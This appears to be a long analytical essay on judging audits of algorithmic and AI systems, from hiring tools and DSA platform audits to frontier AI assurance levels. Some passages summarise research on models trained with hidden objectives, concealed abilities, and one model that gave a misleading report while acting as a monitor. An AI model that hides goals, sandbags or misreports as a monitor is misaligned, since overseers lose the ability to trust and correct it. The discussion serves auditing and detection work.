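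Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Time deserves as much attention as access and information. The British investigators had 240 person-hours over the two phases, and still ran out of time before they could try their most effective technique on every model.

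### When auditors test the same model

Reliability should be tested separately, by having several auditors examine the same system. AuditBench offers a simple version of this test, because the same agent investigated each model 16 times. The agent identified one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs when it used sparse autoencoders. At that rate, two audits of this model with identical tools would produce different results half the time.

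Government AI safety institutes have tried this with separate teams. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published joint exercises by their international network, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none since.

Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore initially scored the model at 89.9 per cent on school mathematics, while the American team scored it at 96.4 per cent. After the teams shared code and read the transcripts together, they traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2 per cent.

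On a reading test, the teams' scores differed because of a decision rather than a mistake. The American team spent time improving its instructions to the model and had it reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 73.3 in the British team's test and 77.5 in Singapore's. If the audit had required a score of at least 80, the model would have passed in one country and failed in two. The British and American teams reported margins of error below half a point, which would not have warned readers of this problem because such margins cover chance variation in the answers but not the auditors' choices.

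Detailed instructions are better for estimating a model's best performance, while basic ones may give results closer to what a casual user gets. The criterion should specify which of these the audit is meant to measure.

The third exercise tested tool-using AI agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, compared human verdicts on the agents' responses with those of two AI judges. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Humans passed about 35 per cent of responses overall, so a judge that failed every response without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35 per cent of the time. The worst results for both AI judges were no better than this.

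The AI judges also tended to be too lenient, which leads to false assurance. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partial compliance, but some AI judges passed it. True disagreement may be higher than reported, because the human annotators could consult the AI judges' verdicts.

In the exercise's cybersecurity tests, changing the agents' instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, while making the answers more random reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. Auditors could use trials like this to learn which settings they must agree on in advance. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Finding out whether the guidance makes auditors agree more often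 will take another joint exercise.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The main objection to known-fault tests is that organisers create the faults themselves, so detection rates may overstate or understate how well a method finds faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted faults easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can also make them harder to find, because the model doesn't have to reason its way to the bad behaviour and so leaves no written trace.

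Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the way researchers plant a fault can change the conclusion about an audit method. They argue that a realistic faulty model should misbehave when it is supposed to, keep its other abilities, and otherwise write and process text much like the original. Many published models don't. They retrained 80 models from a public collection with the same hidden rules but a different training method, and the models recovered much of the ability they had lost. Where general ability recovered most, one tool for reading internal activity also tended to become more useful.

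They then planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in models that answer medical questions, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. The agent found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. It did better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. One internal tool found more evidence of racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less evidence of gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. No single correction can therefore convert the detection rate for planted faults into a rate for natural ones. The agent also started with ten examples of the bias, a hint that real auditors wouldn't have.

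One response is to plant the same fault in several ways, as AuditBench does, and to trust a method only if it works on most of them. Another is to copy faults that have occurred in real systems. For instance, organisers could rebuild New York's DNA software with and without its hidden function and see whether a new team of reviewers finds the function. No test, including this one, covers kinds of faults that nobody has discovered yet.

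The results are also more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method misses an overt saboteur, there is little reason to trust it with a subtle one. Catching an overt saboteur is much weaker evidence of how the method would do against subtle ones. But a method that fails against a team of experts might still catch an ordinary accident.

Systems assumed to be sound also need checking. One of Anthropic's two benign models gave a clearly misleading report when it acted as a monitor, although nobody had trained it to. An auditor who flagged this model would have raised a false alarm about sabotage but correctly identified a problem.

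### Matching the method to the claim

For the claims about hidden faults in this table, a favourable result means little without detection and false-alarm rates for similar faults.

| Claim | Method that can test it | What a favourable result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't receive applicants' sex as an input | Code review, with the settings in use and a check that this code is running | Whether other inputs reveal sex |
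| A woman's name doesn't lower the score | Paired black-box test with many names and the employer's actual prompt | Disadvantage through career gaps or other real differences |
| Women reach the shortlist at no less than 80 per cent of men's rate | Records of real decisions for each job | The cause of any gap, and whether the tool picks good candidates |
| Recommendations don't make viewing more partisan | Simulated users with real viewing histories, compared with the users' own choices | Effects on users whose histories the auditors lack |
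| A political label has no effect on ranking | Code review that traces the label, plus a test with the label switched on and off if a model receives it | Effects in unpublished services |
| A chatbot refuses dangerous requests | Black-box test on a stated range of requests, plus a separate search for failures | Requests and languages outside that range |
| The model isn't concealing an ability | Black-box tests, then training the model on correct examples | Whether a gain from training means concealment or ordinary learning |
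| The model has no hidden objective | Several investigations with different tools, including internals and training data, and people who read individual transcripts | Faults unlike any that the methods have been tested on |
| The company has identified who could be harmed | Impact assessment, checked with affected people and against complaints | How often the harm occurs |
| A safeguard works | Impact assessment to set the target, then black-box tests before and after, and a pilot | Whether it keeps working after the next update |
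| The organisation should use such a system at all | Impact assessment and consultation | The value judgement itself, which no test can settle |

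## Checking who chose the criteria and methods

A reader needs to know who made the choices behind an audit, because a company that picks its auditor can also pick a method that misses the fault it is worried about. Suppose the company that sells the ranking tool knows that the tool deducts points for career gaps. It could hire an auditor who runs only paired tests on names. The tool would pass without anyone lying or reporting a wrong number, because those tests don't check for career gaps.

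### Where the auditee can influence the result

The most obvious way a company can influence an audit is by choosing and paying the auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the company, even if the company makes no threats. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but it lets the platform choose the auditor.

The auditee may also limit the audit's scope or control what the public reads about it. The pymetrics auditors, for example, agreed not to question the four-fifths rule. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of HireVue, a hiring-software company, as evidence that a company that controls publication can manipulate even the work of consultants it hires.

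Finally, the auditor may have helped design what it examines. If a consultant advises the software company to ignore career gaps and later audits whether this worked, the consultant is judging its own advice. New York's hiring law excludes auditors who helped build the tool. The Digital Services Act excludes firms that sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months.

### The Gujarat trial

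The strongest evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factory audits. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules seemed strict in other ways. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

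Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
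2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average, which was less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
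4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the backcheck readings were above it. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of it.

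| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings within the limit in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The last row shows that false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one.

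About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The fall came mainly from water pollution, and even that result narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent significance level when taken alone. The change in air pollution was indistinguishable from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives a 28 per cent cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result for air sound firmer than it was.

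The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants were the most likely to be severely penalised after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where readings were up to one and a half times the limit.

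Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show which part caused the results. Two comparisons provide some hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. At plants under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately after a recent backcheck.

Gujarat has since adopted much of the new system. Software introduced in 2015 assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, expert academic auditors recheck the auditors' work. 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions, including a court order requiring the audits. It also cites broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system had failed, which few AI companies are likely to admit unprompted about their own audits.

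### What carries over to algorithms

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they believe auditors face a conflict of interest, or at least poor incentives, in every third-party audit market. They cite research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

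Gujarat's experience suggests that who pays the auditor matters less than who chooses the auditor. Plants still pay for their audits under the reformed scheme, but they can't choose a lenient auditor or bargain over the fee. The old system also shows that limiting how long an auditor can serve is a weak safeguard by itself, because an auditor who must leave a client after three years may still want a reputation for leniency to attract the next one.

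Backchecks would suit New York's hiring audits well. A second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the original records for a random fifth of the audits. This would expose mismatched counts or scores from a random-number function, provided the city first settled which groups can serve as the benchmark. If each false audit has a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies *k* audits has this chance of facing at least one:

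1 − 0.8ᵏ

The chance is 67 per cent for five false audits and 89 per cent for ten. A firm that audits only one large platform a year would face a 20 per cent chance, so backchecks should also cover a share of the tests within each audit.

The method works less well where auditors don't agree on how to measure something. Gujarat's auditors and backcheckers used the same instruments and procedures, but the American and British teams that tested the same language model got different reading scores because they gave it different instructions. In such cases, paying auditors to agree with a backcheck would reward them for guessing the second auditor's choices, and an auditor who found an unusual fault could lose money for it. An AI system may also change between the audit and the backcheck, so the auditee would have to preserve the tested version.

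Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had several dozen firms, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. By contrast, EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits of large platforms in the EU, according to the DSA Observatory. Choosing randomly among three firms that follow the same professional guidance might make little difference to the result. Auditors also need time to learn how a platform works, so a one-year assignment may be too short. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complex clients.

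### X changes its auditor

X's first audit under the Digital Services Act shows what can happen when the audited company chooses its auditor. FTI Consulting completed the audit on 27 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). The audit's negative conclusions on systemic risk covered duties that the European Commission was already investigating X over. X rejected FTI's recommendations on those duties and then hired the accounting firm BDO for the next audit.

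BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold judgement, in many cases, on duties that the Commission is already investigating. In BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the 75 requirements fall into three groups:

- For 51, BDO's conclusion was positive or positive with comments.
- For 14, nobody had reported any relevant events during the period, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes.
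- For 10, which the Commission was investigating, BDO reached no conclusion. They include the duties on systemic risk that FTI had found X to be breaching.

BDO labelled its overall opinion "negative" because of the ten gaps, and wrote that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

The second group deserves as much attention as the third. It includes the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. In the statement attached to the audit, X's management said that no case had arisen under this duty in about ten months. When an auditor relies on the auditee's statement to decide whether to test a process in operation, readers should know what the auditor did to verify it.

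The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that X wanted a less critical auditor. Only two of the 19 services, X and AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds. If two services had changed for reasons unrelated to their results, the chance that X would be one of them was about one in ten (2 ÷ 19). But price, workload or a disagreement about methods could also explain X's change.

The switch doesn't show that BDO was lenient on the requirements it tested. KPMG (2026) calculated that negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent across all platforms in the second round, so some improvement in X's results would not have been unusual. BDO's silence on the other ten requirements is also weak evidence that it favoured X, because the auditors of four other services under investigation had treated systemic risk similarly a year earlier.

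The case shows that a platform can replace an auditor after an unfavourable result, and that the new auditor can leave the same questions unanswered. Readers of the second audit couldn't learn whether X had corrected the faults FTI found. When an auditor withholds judgement, readers also lose an early warning. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, after an investigation that began in 2023.

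FTI also audits Pornhub, which has refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that FTI rejected the company's reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. This is one case, but it suggests that an auditor can sometimes give bad news to the company that pays it and keep the client.

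### Is the auditor competent?

Independence is of little use if the auditors can't do the work. An accountant may notice that the employer's records are incomplete but not know how to test a language model, while a computer scientist may have the opposite problem.

Published work on AI audits often doesn't specify who should do them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together or with their surroundings. More than half specified no auditor role. About two thirds described several kinds of people sharing the task, often including the system's own developers, so it was unclear who was responsible for the conclusion. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. In American aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete specified training.

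These figures reflect research more than commercial audits, because Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, and about two thirds of the documents proposed or conceptualised an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Sharing the work can also be sensible, as when one radiology team had a radiologist and a data scientist read every case in which the AI had failed. But such a team still needs a named person who decides whether the system passes, and that person shouldn't work for the system's developer.

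Accreditation can help show that an auditor is competent. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. A certificate from a body that meets this standard is some evidence that qualified people examined those procedures, but it doesn't establish that a particular ranking tool treats women fairly.

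California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting the public report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify an auditor, but enrolment is evidence of competence only if applicants have to demonstrate their skills. An evaluator should check whether the register is in force and which audits it covers before treating an auditor's absence from it as a warning.

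A reader can learn more from a description of the team. FTI Consulting (2024) listed the roles and experience of the people who worked on its audit of X. One analyst had experience of "third party technology audits and assessments". That is relevant, but a reader can't tell from it whether the analyst could, for example, design a test with simulated users. The best evidence would be the team's own detection and false-alarm rates on systems with known faults.

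### Paid auditors and uninvited outsiders

The main argument for letting the auditee pay is that the auditor gets access. FTI could ask X for an internal document and report that it was missing, which an uninvited researcher could hardly have done. A willing company can also open its systems within days, and it pays for the audit. Davis and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the audits in their review took an internal approach, and they suggest that restricted access helps explain why insiders play such large roles.

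But paying doesn't guarantee complete access. When researchers audited AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's dependence on outside suppliers for data and models limited what the researchers could examine. An employer that buys the ranking tool has the same problem, because it can't show auditors code that only the vendor holds.

Unpaid outside auditors can choose what to examine. An outside audit called Gender Shades measured differences between demographic groups before the US government's regular tests of face recognition did. An auditor whose contract covered only overall accuracy might never have looked for those differences. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations with prompting lawsuits, voluntary moratoriums and product redesigns.

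But outsiders have incentives of their own. A researcher or journalist who finds a scandal will usually get more attention than one who finds nothing, which could encourage false alarms. They also tend to study systems that are easy to access, such as social media, more than those that employers or governments use out of public view. Nobody has to pay them to check a year later whether the company fixed the problem, so these follow-up checks often go unfunded.

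Some arrangements combine the advantages of commissioned and outside audits. In Gujarat's, the auditee still provides money and access but doesn't choose the auditor. For the ranking tool, 50 employers could each pay £2,000 into a fund, and a public body could pick an auditor at random from a list of qualified teams. The vendor would have to give that team access under a confidentiality agreement. Representatives of job applicants could choose some of the tests, which would add the main advantage of an outside audit.

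A good contract can achieve part of this without a new institution. The pymetrics contract included advance payment and a right to publish. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that also required payment in advance. Such terms protect the current audit, but the company can still hire a different auditor next time.

Raji and colleagues argue that auditing needs several reforms together, including independent selection and payment of auditors, access, clear standards and publication of results. The Gujarat trial partly supports this view. Duflo and colleagues reason that higher pay without backchecks would let auditors pocket the money, and that backchecks without random assignment would let plants look for a lenient auditor.

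### What an evaluator should ask the auditors to disclose

- **Selection.** Who chose the auditor, who else was considered, and who can end the contract?
- **Payment.** Who paid, how much and when, and could the result affect any part of the fee? The report should also give the hours worked. A fee below the cost of the tests described is a strong warning, as it was in Gujarat.
- **Other business.** What else has the auditor sold to the auditee in recent years, and what does it hope to sell? Did anyone on the team advise on the system or its safeguards?
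- **Choice of criteria and methods.** Who proposed each one? Which tests did the auditors want to run but leave out, and why?
- **Unverified statements.** Which conclusions depend on something the auditee said and nobody checked?
- **Control of the report.** Who saw a draft, what changed afterwards, and who can redact or withhold the final version? Has the auditee commissioned other audits of the same system that it didn't publish?
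- **Competence.** Who carried out each test, what relevant experience did they have, and who takes responsibility for the conclusion?
- **Change of auditor.** Why did the previous auditor leave, in both sides' words? The new auditor should list every unfavourable finding from the last audit and state whether the fault remains, has gone or was not examined.

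## Stating and reading an audit opinion when standards are unsettled

An audit opinion is the auditors' formal judgment of whether the auditee met the criteria. A label such as "positive" leaves out most of what a reader needs, including how strong the evidence was and how many errors the auditors would tolerate.

### Assurance and materiality

Accountants can give an opinion with reasonable assurance, stating that the auditee complied, or with limited assurance, stating only that they found no sign of noncompliance. The weaker statement could be true even if they did very little work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits to give reasonable assurance. Zornetta points out that there are few precedents for applying such a strict standard to a company's internal systems.

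Neither kind of opinion means that there were no errors, because auditors disregard deviations below their materiality threshold. In EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), the threshold for many duties was 5 per cent. YouTube failed such a duty if a control was faulty for more than 5 per cent of the audited period, or if more than 5 per cent of cases were wrong. The period lasted 278 days, so a control could be out of action for almost two weeks without YouTube failing the duty. If YouTube made ten million moderation decisions in that time, it could get 500,000 of them wrong and still pass.

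EY could also fail YouTube for a smaller deviation that was serious in some other way. Even so, a single figure for so many duties is hard to justify, because an error rate of 5 per cent may be tolerable for late notices but far too high for advertising aimed at children.

The samples were also small for so precise a threshold. Where EY could rely on several controls, its minimum sample from a large population was 25 items. If it found one error that seemed random, it tested at least 15 more. Suppose EY passed a process whenever those 15 were clean. A process with a true error rate of 10 per cent, twice the threshold, would then pass about one time in nine:

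0.9²⁵ + (25 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁴) × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11

The first term is the chance of 25 clean items, and the second is the chance of one error followed by 15 clean items. EY had evidence besides these samples, so its real error rate may have been lower.

When EY had only one control to test, it either enlarged the sample, for example to 60, or did additional work. Testing 60 items and finding no errors is just enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. But the additional work could include a written statement from management, which is not independent evidence.

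### Why nearly every platform failed

By Zornetta's count, YouTube complied with 62 of the 65 duties that EY assessed. EY's overall opinion was still "Qualified (Negative)", because under the European Commission's rules one failed duty makes the overall opinion negative.

Two of the failures concerned YouTube's transparency reports. YouTube did not specify how many suspensions for unfounded complaints related to its own service, and it did not give figures on moderators' languages consistently from one report to the next. According to Zornetta's table, the third failure concerned the duty to send moderation decisions to the Commission's public database.

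A platform that takes its duties seriously can easily fail a rule this strict. If it had a 98 per cent chance of passing each of 65 duties, and the results were independent, it would have a 27 per cent chance of passing them all (0.98⁶⁵). The true chance would be somewhat higher because failures tend to cluster. Poor records, for example, can affect several duties at once.

This helps to explain why 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round received adverse or qualified opinions, according to *From regulation to reality* in KPMG's *Compact*. In accounting, a qualified opinion means the auditee complied except for named faults, while an adverse opinion means the faults were serious and widespread. The Commission's rules call both "negative".

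The 18 also include some services whose auditors reached no overall conclusion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) lists AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram as having an overall disclaimer or no opinion. Zornetta's tables also classify YouTube's three negative conclusions as "partly compliant" rather than "not compliant". A reader comparing platforms should therefore count the failed duties and read what each failure was.

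Wikipedia was the only platform with no failures. Its auditor, Holistic AI, did not use the accountants' usual standard, and KPMG could not tell which standard it used instead. KPMG competes for the same work, but its criticism is fair because a reader who doesn't know the standard can't tell whether Holistic AI would have failed YouTube for the same gaps.

### What EY did at YouTube

The entries for individual duties are much more informative than the overall opinion. EY read source code, internal documents and meeting minutes, interviewed managers, and ran some of its own tests.

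| Duty | What EY did | Conclusion | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users declare paid promotion | Uploaded a test video, declared a promotion in it and checked that the database recorded this | Positive with comments | How many promotions users fail to declare |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Inspected the code of the model that infers users' ages, and log queries for users declared or inferred to be under 18 | Positive | What happens to minors whom the model takes for adults |
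| Explain the main factors behind recommendations | Read the public explanation and, for another duty, compared it with a recommender system's code | Positive | How much each factor counts in practice |
| Assess systemic risks | Reviewed YouTube's method, scores and reasons | Positive with comments | Whether the scores were right |
| Put effective safeguards in place | Reviewed plans, but found no completed measure to test | Positive | Whether any safeguard worked |
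| Keep a public archive of advertisements | Found that some deleted advertisements were missing until February 2024, but could not establish how many | Positive with comments | Whether the gap was material |

The advertising test may be adequate for the law, which protects users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. But a parent could misread the test, because the log queries would not cover a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 if the model's estimate matched that claim.

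The conclusion on safeguards is the most misleading. YouTube had not finished validating any of its new measures by the end of the audit period, so EY marked the criteria on effectiveness and fundamental rights as not applicable. EY passed YouTube mainly for identifying suitable measures and planning them. It disclosed this in its entry for the duty, but it rated the duty "positive" in its summary chart, the same as duties it had tested directly. EY would have been clearer if it had given a positive conclusion on the planning and none on effectiveness.

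EY wrote that the advertisements missing from the archive were potentially material and that it couldn't obtain the evidence to find out. That is hard to reconcile with a conclusion of "positive with comments", which under the Commission's rules still means that the auditors have reasonable assurance of compliance. Yet EY gave a negative conclusion for a missing breakdown in a transparency report, so the labels don't rank faults by seriousness.

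EY asked YouTube to document its risk-assessment ratings well enough for auditors to repeat them, which suggests that EY's approval of the ratings depended partly on managers' explanations. YouTube didn't formalise its policy for spotting high-risk new features until 7 February 2024, more than halfway through the period. Managers told EY that they had launched no such feature, and EY accepted their reasons for a sample of new features. An informal process may have existed earlier, but EY doesn't explain in its entry how the late policy fits with a threshold of 95 per cent of the period.

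EY addressed its report to Google, the Commission and the national regulator, and wrote that nobody else, including YouTube's users, should use it, even though the law requires the report to be published.

### No opinion on the algorithms

Near the front of the report, EY states that it gives no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Its reasons are that it examined only some aspects of some systems, and that algorithms may be imprecise or reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel found similar passages in EY's other audits, in KPMG's audit of TikTok and in Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn, and calls these disclaimers a "white flag". On this view, the possibility that an algorithm is biased is a reason to investigate it.

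EY's caution is partly justified. Confirming that the code uses watch history, as YouTube's public explanation states, does not show that the recommendations are harmless, and an auditor should say so. But EY also gave a favourable conclusion on YouTube's duty to assess risks from the design of its service, "including algorithmic systems". Without a view of that design, EY could judge whether YouTube had followed a reasonable process, but could hardly judge whether it had assessed the risks correctly.

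The Commission's rules leave room for this approach. Auditors must always analyse evidence on compliance, including evidence about algorithms, but they have to run tests only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. Holznagel asks how an auditor could have no doubts about recommender systems after years of research, press coverage and whistleblowing. That is a persuasive case for testing, but it doesn't show what a test would have found at YouTube, where researchers have reached conflicting results.

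### Declining to reach a conclusion

A disclaimer of opinion can protect readers from a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but it can also leave them without a conclusion on the duties they care about most. KPMG found multiple disclaimers for nine of the 19 platforms. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties that the Commission was investigating, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's.

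EY gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation because, it said, the investigation might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence". Holznagel replies that Article 37 of the Act makes no exception for such duties, and considers other possible justifications. Confidentiality would justify redacting the published report but not skipping the audit. A lack of cooperation from Facebook might have been an excuse, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Companies have only limited protection against self-incrimination, and the auditors didn't raise that argument. FTI's audit of X also showed that an auditor could reach conclusions on duties under investigation.

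EY has a better argument than Holznagel allows. The Commission's rules let auditors withhold a conclusion if they explain why they could not reach reasonable assurance, and an auditor who suspects that important evidence exists elsewhere may honestly lack that assurance. But auditors could still run their tests and publish the results without giving a conclusion. Facebook's users might then learn how often its complaints process failed in a sample, even if nobody had decided whether that broke the law.

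Auditors also issue disclaimers for reasons unrelated to investigations. According to KPMG, Zalando's auditor issued some on duties that nobody could yet test, such as one that depended on an official list the Commission had not published. These disclaimers account for some of the 18 inconclusive results for Zalando that Zornetta treats as a sign of verification problems. In the same circumstances, other auditors left such duties out of scope or gave a positive conclusion.

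### Checking platforms' own figures

Platforms must publish counts of their moderation decisions, and auditors should be able to check these more easily than a claim that a safeguard is effective. Zornetta read the public versions of all 19 first-round reports to see how auditors had checked the counts. Most auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and compared samples of the published figures with the platform's internal data. Few systematically compared transparency reports with the Commission's database, which contains platforms' explanations of individual decisions.

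EY found that YouTube's published figures matched an internal dashboard. To check that the dashboard was complete, EY inspected a review document that YouTube's teams had filled in. If those teams had overlooked a category of removals, the dashboard and the published report could both be wrong and still match.

Deloitte's audits gave more informative results. Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to Zalando's internal data and got different numbers from the published ones. At Booking.com, it found errors in the reported number of orders from national authorities. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its figures, so Deloitte could not design an alternative test and reached no conclusion.

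Zornetta considers reasonable assurance "effectively impossible" for this kind of data without shared benchmarks. That seems too pessimistic, since Deloitte's recalculation at Zalando was a simple test with a clear answer. Comparing a platform's totals with the Commission's database would also be useful, although the two can differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for what counts as one decision. Auditors may also have done more checking than Zornetta could see, because platforms can redact the public versions of audit reports.

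### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most capable AI systems to state how much they took on trust. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access and time | What the auditors still assume | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system and a little non-public information | The company's statements are largely true | Already |
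| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents and staff interviews | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
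| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a second system that the company didn't mention. At AAL-2, they might confirm that they had repeated the company's tests and that the company had followed its own rule for releasing the model. They could expect to catch most deliberate concealment only from AAL-3 up, and a reader who thoroughly distrusts the company would have good reason to accept the result only at AAL-4.

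Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the only level they reported as achievable at the time, as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. The date they gave for AAL-2 has passed, but reaching that level depended on better protection for companies' secrets and more standardised methods. A reader should ask for evidence that the auditors had the access listed in the table before accepting that an audit reached AAL-2.

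The assumptions are the most useful part of the scheme because readers can decide whether to accept them. The confidence attached to each level is less well supported. It depends on access, time and independence, and nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from demand for deeper audits.

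A single assurance level can also be too coarse for a whole audit. EY spent about seven months auditing YouTube and saw code and internal documents, which resembles AAL-2. For the claim that YouTube had launched no high-risk feature, however, it relied heavily on managers' explanations, which is closer to AAL-1. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions behind each important conclusion as well as the overall level.

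### Reporting results under rival criteria

Reporting two results, as suggested earlier for Facebook's 72-hour limit, also works when nobody has settled what a word like "fair" requires.

Suppose the invented ranking tool receives applications from 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and shortlists 1,000 of the men and 900 of the women. All applicants also took the employer's skills test, which 1,500 men and 1,700 women passed. Among those who passed, the tool shortlisted 900 men (60 per cent) and 816 women (48 per cent). The auditors could report this in five steps.

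| Step | What the auditors report |
|---|---|
| 1. State each criterion and its source | **A:** Women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. The employer chose this from federal guidelines that the EEOC has since voted to rescind. **B:** Among people who passed the skills test, the two rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points. A group representing applicants proposed this. |
| 2. Give the result under each, with its uncertainty | **A:** The ratio is 0.90 (95 per cent interval 0.83 to 0.98). **B:** The gap is 12 points (9 to 15). |
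| 3. Say whether the verdict changes | The tool passes A and fails B. It would fail A only if the minimum were above 0.90, and pass B only if the limit were at least 12 points. |
| 4. List what nobody examined | Whether the skills test predicts performance in the job; race, age and disability; people who gave up before finishing the application; the cause of the gap |
| 5. Name the changes that would end the findings' validity | A new version of the tool, a different cut-off, a new skills test or a markedly different group of applicants |

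The third step lets readers apply their own threshold without repeating the audit. A reader who thinks employers should require a ratio of at least 0.95 can see that the tool fails. Readers can also see that the tool would have shortlisted 204 more of the women who passed the test if it had shortlisted them at the men's rate, which they could not work out from the ratio alone.

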